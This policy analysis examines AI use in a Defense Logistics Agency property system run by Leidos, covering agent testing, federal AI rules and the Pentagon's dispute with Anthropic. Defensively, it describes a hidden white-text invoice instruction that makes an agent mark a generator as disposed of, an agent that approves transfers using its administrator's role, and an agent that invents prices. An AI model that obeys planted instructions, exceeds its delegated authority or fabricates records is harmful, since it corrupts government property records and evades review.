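Roberts has urged people not to wait for perfect data. "We are already making decisions based on imperfect data," he said at a logistics conference in February 2026, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. This is good advice for a tool that flags records, since bad data is the reason to have the tool, but it would be poor advice for an agent that edits them, because the agent would be using some bad records as evidence for changing others.

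### Predictive maintenance after two decades

The military has much longer experience with predicting repairs. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. The Pentagon issued its first policy on this in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had pilot projects but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials gave examples of fewer unplanned repairs and of accidents possibly avoided on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets. They acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience and that the services generally had no measures for judging the results.

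GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine, including all four on putting someone in charge. Six of the seven still open are for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set numerical goals or monitor whether the forecasts work. The Navy has done better, and now tracks scheduled and unscheduled repair hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. Its guidance has required annual reporting since April 2025.

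Predictive maintenance is spreading anyway. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that it is one of the most popular uses of AI among the Air Force executives who manage groups of programmes. Some programmes already have it, and it is particularly attractive for old aircraft whose parts are hard to get. Its popularity among managers doesn't show how well it works, though, and after more than 20 years one might expect more measurements of its results.

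The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a standard way to mark parts that mechanics removed because of a predicted failure. Without the mark, a healthy pump that a mechanic replaced early looks the same in the records as one that broke. A model trained on those records would underestimate how long pumps last and recommend replacing them even earlier. ELMS records repairs for many units, so if anyone wants to use its data for forecasting, adding a field for why each part was removed may improve the predictions more than using a more advanced model.

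### Testing an agent before it touches a record

Neither DLA nor Leidos appears to have published a test of an AI agent on property records, so any estimate of the risk is a guess. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step correction without an error about 90% of the time, assuming errors are independent and the agent doesn't fix them.

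A useful test would be fairly inexpensive. DLA could copy a few thousand records that people had recently checked by hand, plant known errors in some of them, and run the agent on the copy. It should count the errors the agent fixed, the errors it missed, and the correct records it damaged. The last number is the most important and the hardest to estimate. If an agent damaged none of 1,000 correct records, its true damage rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 80 million records, that would mean 240,000 damaged records. Approving an agent for the whole system would therefore require a far larger test than approving it for one warehouse.

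### What could go wrong if AI could edit records

A language model can invent a believable answer when it doesn't have a real one. If an agent can't find the invoice for a laptop, it may enter a typical price, and nothing in the record will look wrong. DLA could require every change to include its source document, and ordinary code could then check that the price appears there. This would leave more fields blank and send more cases to a clerk. A blank field is much better than a made-up one, but an agency under pressure to show complete records before an audit may disagree.

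Human review is the usual safeguard, but reviewers become less careful over time. If 98 of every 100 proposals are right, a clerk who approves everything will rarely hear a complaint. The Defense Logistics Agency lists overreliance among the limits of AI, and its remedy is a central process for responsible use. Planting known mistakes among the proposals to see which clerks catch them might work better. In the worked example, adding one planted case for every 50 flags would take about 110 hours, a small addition for learning whether the other 5,600 hours of review are doing any good.

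Approval by a second person takes more time. If a second reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 18,000 real corrections, that would add 1,500 hours of work. If each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the bad changes, together they miss only 4%. But a reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a change will probably look less carefully, so ELMS would need to hide the first decision until the second person had made theirs.

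Attached documents create a security problem. Clerks can attach invoices and warranties to ELMS records, and some of those files come from outside the government. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. Someone could use white letters on a white background to hide an instruction in an invoice, such as one to mark a generator as disposed of. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but an AI agent might follow it. DLA is aware of the general danger. Roberts spoke in April about protecting AI-driven decision pipelines, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DLA CIO*.

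No filter reliably catches every such instruction, so it is safer to limit what an agent can do after reading one. DLA could have one model read the invoice and pass only a few fields in a fixed format, such as a price and a date, to separate software that makes the change. A hidden instruction could still falsify the price, but it couldn't cause a generator to be disposed of. This setup is less flexible, because a note saying that the supplier sent a different model of the item wouldn't fit into any of the fields, and a person would have to find it.

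An agent can also do damage while following honest instructions. Suppose an administrator tells it to clear the table of pending transactions, meaning that it should chase the people who need to approve them. The agent has the administrator's role, so it can approve the transfers itself, and it does. ELMS would not flag the approvals, because it checks for permission and the agent had it.

The remedy is to give the agent its own account, with a narrower role than that of the person it works for and a cap on how many records it can change in a day. Somebody has to define that role for each task and each agency, and deal with jobs that stop halfway because the agent lacks a permission it needs. This is tedious, and people who tire of it tend to give the agent a broader role.

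Read-only access removes most of these dangers. The agent can still mislead a clerk, and it could still leak sensitive data if it can send messages, but it can't change a record. Clerks then have to type in the corrections they accept. At two minutes each, 18,000 corrections would take 600 hours, just over a tenth of the time the review itself takes. For most of the jobs AI might do in ELMS, the added safety seems well worth the extra work.

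If DLA does let an agent write, it will need a log of the old value, the new value and the evidence for each change, and a way to undo them. Storing the log costs little, but reading it takes staff time, and if nobody reads it, it only helps after the damage is done. Undoing a change gets harder as other work builds on it. If an agent wrongly lists a radio as lost and the unit orders another, restoring the record won't cancel the order. DLA could hold an agent's changes overnight before any other system sees them, but the records would then be a day out of date. Disposal needs a stricter rule, because once someone has cut up a forklift for scrap, restoring its record in ELMS won't recover it.

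## Rules and oversight for AI in this contract

Whether anyone has to take precautions with an agent in ELMS depends first on whether federal law classes ELMS as a national security system or as ordinary government IT. National security systems include those that handle intelligence, secret codes or the command of forces, form part of a weapon, hold information that is always classified, or are critical to military missions. The law excludes routine business software from the mission-critical category, such as software for logistics, payroll, finance and personnel management.

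ELMS fits that exception well because it is a logistics ledger that feeds agencies' accounts. Its small-arms registry lists rifles but isn't needed to fire them. The exception covers routine logistics software even when a mission depends on it, so it would still apply if a commander considered the module that sets each unit's equipment allowance critical to the mission. This is a reading of the law, as DLA doesn't appear to have published its own determination.

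The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is easier to rule out because it covers weapons that can select and attack targets, and its purpose is to keep human judgment over the use of force. An AI agent in the property system doesn't use force, though it could make expensive mistakes, such as wrongly writing off a forklift.

### The White House memoranda

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) should apply to ELMS. Both exclude AI that forms part of a national security system, but ELMS is apparently a business system.

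*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, their safety or high-value government property. An agency must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and make sure a human can step in. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and one that can't must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

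A tool that suggests a stock number to a clerk would hardly count as high-impact. An agent that closed rifle shipments by itself might, and so might one whose findings determined whether a custodian had to pay for a lost radio. A tool is harder to classify if clerks are supposed to check its suggestions but nearly always accept them, because the AI is then effectively making decisions that are formally the clerks'.

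The agency makes the first judgment about whether its AI is high-impact, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. For example, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. If that view holds, a tool that flags odd laptop prices is very unlikely to count as high-impact.

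OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for buying AI. It applies to purchases for which an agency invited offers from about October 2025 onward, which almost certainly includes the ELMS order. DLA's contracting staff would have to settle who owns the data and the code, make it practical to change suppliers, and bar the vendor from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. DLA would not be fined for leaving these terms out, but in 2031 Leidos could be the only company able to run the tools DLA has paid for.

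Leidos's announcement most likely means that the company will only use AI to write code. In that case, OMB's M-25-22 is much weaker, because DLA is buying software support and the AI is the contractor's own tool. The memo tells agencies to consider making contractors disclose such use, but doesn't require disclosure in every case.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers language models that agencies buy. It requires models to be nonpartisan unless a user asks otherwise, which has little bearing on reading equipment invoices. Its documentation requirements could be more useful. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, they include details of training, measures against risk, benchmark scores and a way for users to report bad output. The memorandum is due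 to expire after two years, in December 2027, when the ELMS contract could still have more than three and a half years to run.

The two April 2025 memoranda were very probably still in force in December 2026. Both are on the White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026, and no later title on it looks like a replacement. The personnel office was still using the high-impact category at the end of August. President Trump signed a directive in June to speed up AI in national security agencies, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes it as covering partnerships with AI companies and the protection of advanced models and data centres.

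### What the Pentagon adds

Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that treats military AI as a race. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline would be difficult to meet for any model built into ELMS, whose last two known releases before the new contract came nine weeks apart. A team that swapped models every month would also have to repeat its tests every month, because a new model makes different mistakes.

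He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to a court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under such a clause, the supplier can't forbid uses that the law allows, and a supplier that refuses the clause risks losing the business. The deadline for adding it fell in July, so a contract that began around 1 September should include it if DLA is buying AI services. The clause would change little for ELMS, since AI companies don't object to their products being used to count equipment.

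The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth is more sceptical of "responsible AI" in his strategy, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the principles. For ELMS, "traceable" would mean that staff could find out why a tool proposed a change, and "governable" that they could switch it off. There is no penalty if they can't, so the principles matter only if DLA writes them into requirements that Leidos has to meet.

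A Pentagon system can't run until a senior official accepts its security risks in writing. Leidos would gather the evidence, assessors would test it, and the official would approve the system, set conditions or refuse. Putting a language model inside ELMS would probably count as a major change and need a new assessment of where the data goes, who hosts the model and what its account can do. The Pentagon announced in September 2025 that it would shift from periodic paperwork to continuous monitoring, which should suit software that changes often.

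A coding assistant on Leidos's own network falls outside that authorisation, but Leidos still has to protect sensitive defence information and report cyberattacks on it within 72 hours. General rules like these carry heavier penalties than any of the rules written for AI. If a programmer pasted ELMS records into a public chatbot, the company could be in breach of its contract. If Leidos lied about its security to get paid, the government could sue for three times its losses.

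Under the government's internal control standards, agencies must separate duties among their staff. No single person should approve a transaction, record it, review it and hold the property, because someone who could do all four could steal a radio and write it off. Auditors test whether each agency has divided the work and report a weakness if it hasn't, which can lead to more counting of property.

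AI agents can comply with this rule without providing the protection it was meant to ensure. The standards were written for people, who seldom make the same mistake at the same time. If one agent proposes a disposal and a second agent, with its own account and role, approves it, ELMS records two users. But if both agents run on the same model, a misleading invoice that causes an error in the first will probably cause the same error in the second.

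Auditors also need evidence of why a record changed, but federal records rules may not require agencies to keep it. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output may become an official record when an agency relies on it in a decision or puts it into an agency system. A price that an agent enters in ELMS would probably qualify. But agencies may treat some of the material behind it as "intermediary" records, which they can destroy once the next record exists. DLA could therefore legally delete the material showing how the agent arrived at a price of $1,150, leaving an auditor with no explanation for it. DLA would be wise to keep that material until the audit is over.

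The table applies these rules to four possible uses of AI. The answers are inferences, since DLA has announced none of the uses.

| Use | High-impact under M-25-21? | New security approval for ELMS? | Separation of duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers use a coding assistant | No | Probably not, if the tool stays outside ELMS | Someone other than the author approves each change |
| A chatbot answers users' questions | Probably not | Yes, if it runs inside ELMS | Little concern, as it can't change records |
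| A tool flags suspicious records | Probably not | Yes, if it runs inside ELMS | Clerks decide, and ELMS logs who did |
| An agent edits or disposes of records | Possibly, for weapons and other valuable items | Yes | A person approves what the agent proposes |

Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain related firms on defence work, with limited exceptions. It also requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI and include them in its purchasing rules. Leidos must comply with the ban now, but the security requirements will bind it only once the Pentagon adds them to its contract. Congress writes a new act each year and usually finishes it in December, so more requirements may follow soon.

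### When a supplier's terms don't fit

Leidos is the intermediary between DLA and the model's maker, so it can't promise DLA "any lawful use" of the model if its licence from the maker forbids some lawful uses. It may face a similar problem over ownership if DLA wants rights in a tool that the maker won't give up. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over both permitted uses and ownership in late 2025.

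The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began over such terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human intervention, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon says that keeping Claude in its systems endangers national security. Anthropic considers the label unlawful and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that it had no proper notice or chance to respond. Two courts have reached different conclusions about separate designations made under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked one as unlawful retaliation, though MeriTalk notes that she left the Pentagon free to choose another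 vendor by lawful means. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree.

Leidos therefore can't safely put Claude inside ELMS. The appeals court accepted that "continued integration of Claude" into Pentagon systems was a risk, whether the department or a contractor did it. It is less clear whether Leidos can use Claude to write ELMS code. Government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the designation at issue there didn't stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write Pentagon software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.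 But Lin has since struck down that designation, and the lawyers' assurance may not cover the surviving one. MeriTalk reported in April that the remaining designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

Contractors have good reason to be cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Leidos may not need to go that far. The government's lawyers also said that contractors could use Claude on work for other customers, so the Leidos engineers working on British air traffic control can apparently keep using Claude Code. For ELMS, Leidos can fall back on its agreement with OpenAI.

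An AI supplier can become unusable within months. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline was 2 September, about a day after the new ELMS contract probably started. If Leidos had built a record-checking tool around Claude, it would have had six months to replace the model and retest the tool. Under a fixed-price contract, Leidos would normally bear that cost unless DLA had agreed to share it.

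Seventeen former national security officials warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", not just AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). They fear that future administrations could punish any firm that falls out of favour. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it gave more weight to the danger that judges would end up managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

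### Who can check the results

DLA's programme office can best judge the AI. It can compare helpdesk tickets, release dates and faults before and after Leidos introduces a tool, and it can recommend against buying another year of the contract if nothing improves. But much of this data comes from Leidos, and the office has its own reasons to present the programme as a success. It could judge the AI better if the contract required Leidos to hand over the raw figures, including those for changes the AI got wrong.

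The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent. It could ask the auditors who produce the yearly ELMS controls report to look at AI-written changes, and it can open its own inquiry. GAO does similar work for Congress. Neither can order DLA to fix anything, though a public recommendation that stays open for years is embarrassing. Congress can hold hearings or cut the budget, but it is unlikely to spend much time on a contract worth $19 million a year.

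GAO has found gaps in how the Pentagon tracks and buys AI. In 2022 it reported that the department's first inventory of AI projects was incomplete because the department had put off counting classified projects and those funded from operating budgets. The inventory could easily miss AI in a support contract like this one for the same reason, since the budget would list only software support. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. These findings are old, and the "any lawful use" clause does provide some guidance, but only on what the Pentagon may do with a model. Buyers also need to know how to tell whether a model works.

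The most recent official scrutiny of the Pentagon's AI buying came from the two courts that reviewed how it excluded a supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation it reviewed. Neither court assessed how well the Pentagon checks the AI it buys.

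According to GovWin's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings*, a March 2026 OMB memorandum directs agencies to start gathering data on IT vendors' prices and how much agencies use those vendors. DLA might be able to compare Leidos's rates with that data. OMB followed in April with a push towards commercial products, which could make ELMS harder to justify. DLA will have a better argument for keeping the system if AI makes custom software much cheaper to maintain. Otherwise, officials may ask why the Pentagon can't buy a property system off the shelf, as DLA did for its warehouses.

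The public can see very little. Most federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year and report any waivers, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows "limited exceptions". The Pentagon was exempt from listing its individual uses under the earlier rules, and probably still is. Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request for the statement of work, the test results or any high-impact assessment, though Leidos could object to the release of confidential business information. Requesters may need to be persistent, as The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

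### Speed against safeguards

The current administration sees delay as the bigger danger. Vought tells agencies to "seize the opportunity" to apply American AI. In an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the White House asks chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Hegseth argues in his January strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

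Delays do cause problems in ELMS. The Marine Corps waited almost 16 months to attach papers to closed documents, and an extra approval for each AI tool could make such waits longer. Clerks who can't get an approved tool may also turn to an unapproved one. But Hegseth's argument depends on an enemy moving faster, and correcting the Air Force's laptop prices a month late would give an enemy little advantage.

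Supporters of stronger safeguards argue that these safeguards help adoption. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, believes that risk assessments, public inventories and ways to challenge a decision play "an outsized role" in building trust in government AI. Its argument mainly concerns people who deal with the government, such as benefits applicants. The public doesn't use ELMS, but some of this reasoning applies to its staff. A custodian who faces a bill for a missing radio should be able to find out whether a person or an AI last changed the record, and on what evidence.

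The cost of testing is a fair objection, but the total depends on how many tools need it. If testing and documenting one tool takes 500 hours, it would cost about $52,000 at the rate Leidos billed in 2024, or 0.3% of a year's contract value. That would be well worth spending on an agent that can edit records across ELMS. If DLA required the same work for 20 small tools, such as a search box for release notes, it would spend more than $1 million, over 5% of the year's contract value, for little benefit.

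The level of testing should depend on what a tool can change. Coding assistants need careful code review more than extra AI paperwork, while agents that edit records need the full set of tests. For both kinds of tool, DLA could publish a page or two on what each one does, how often it is wrong and who approves its work, without revealing anything useful to a thief or a hacker.
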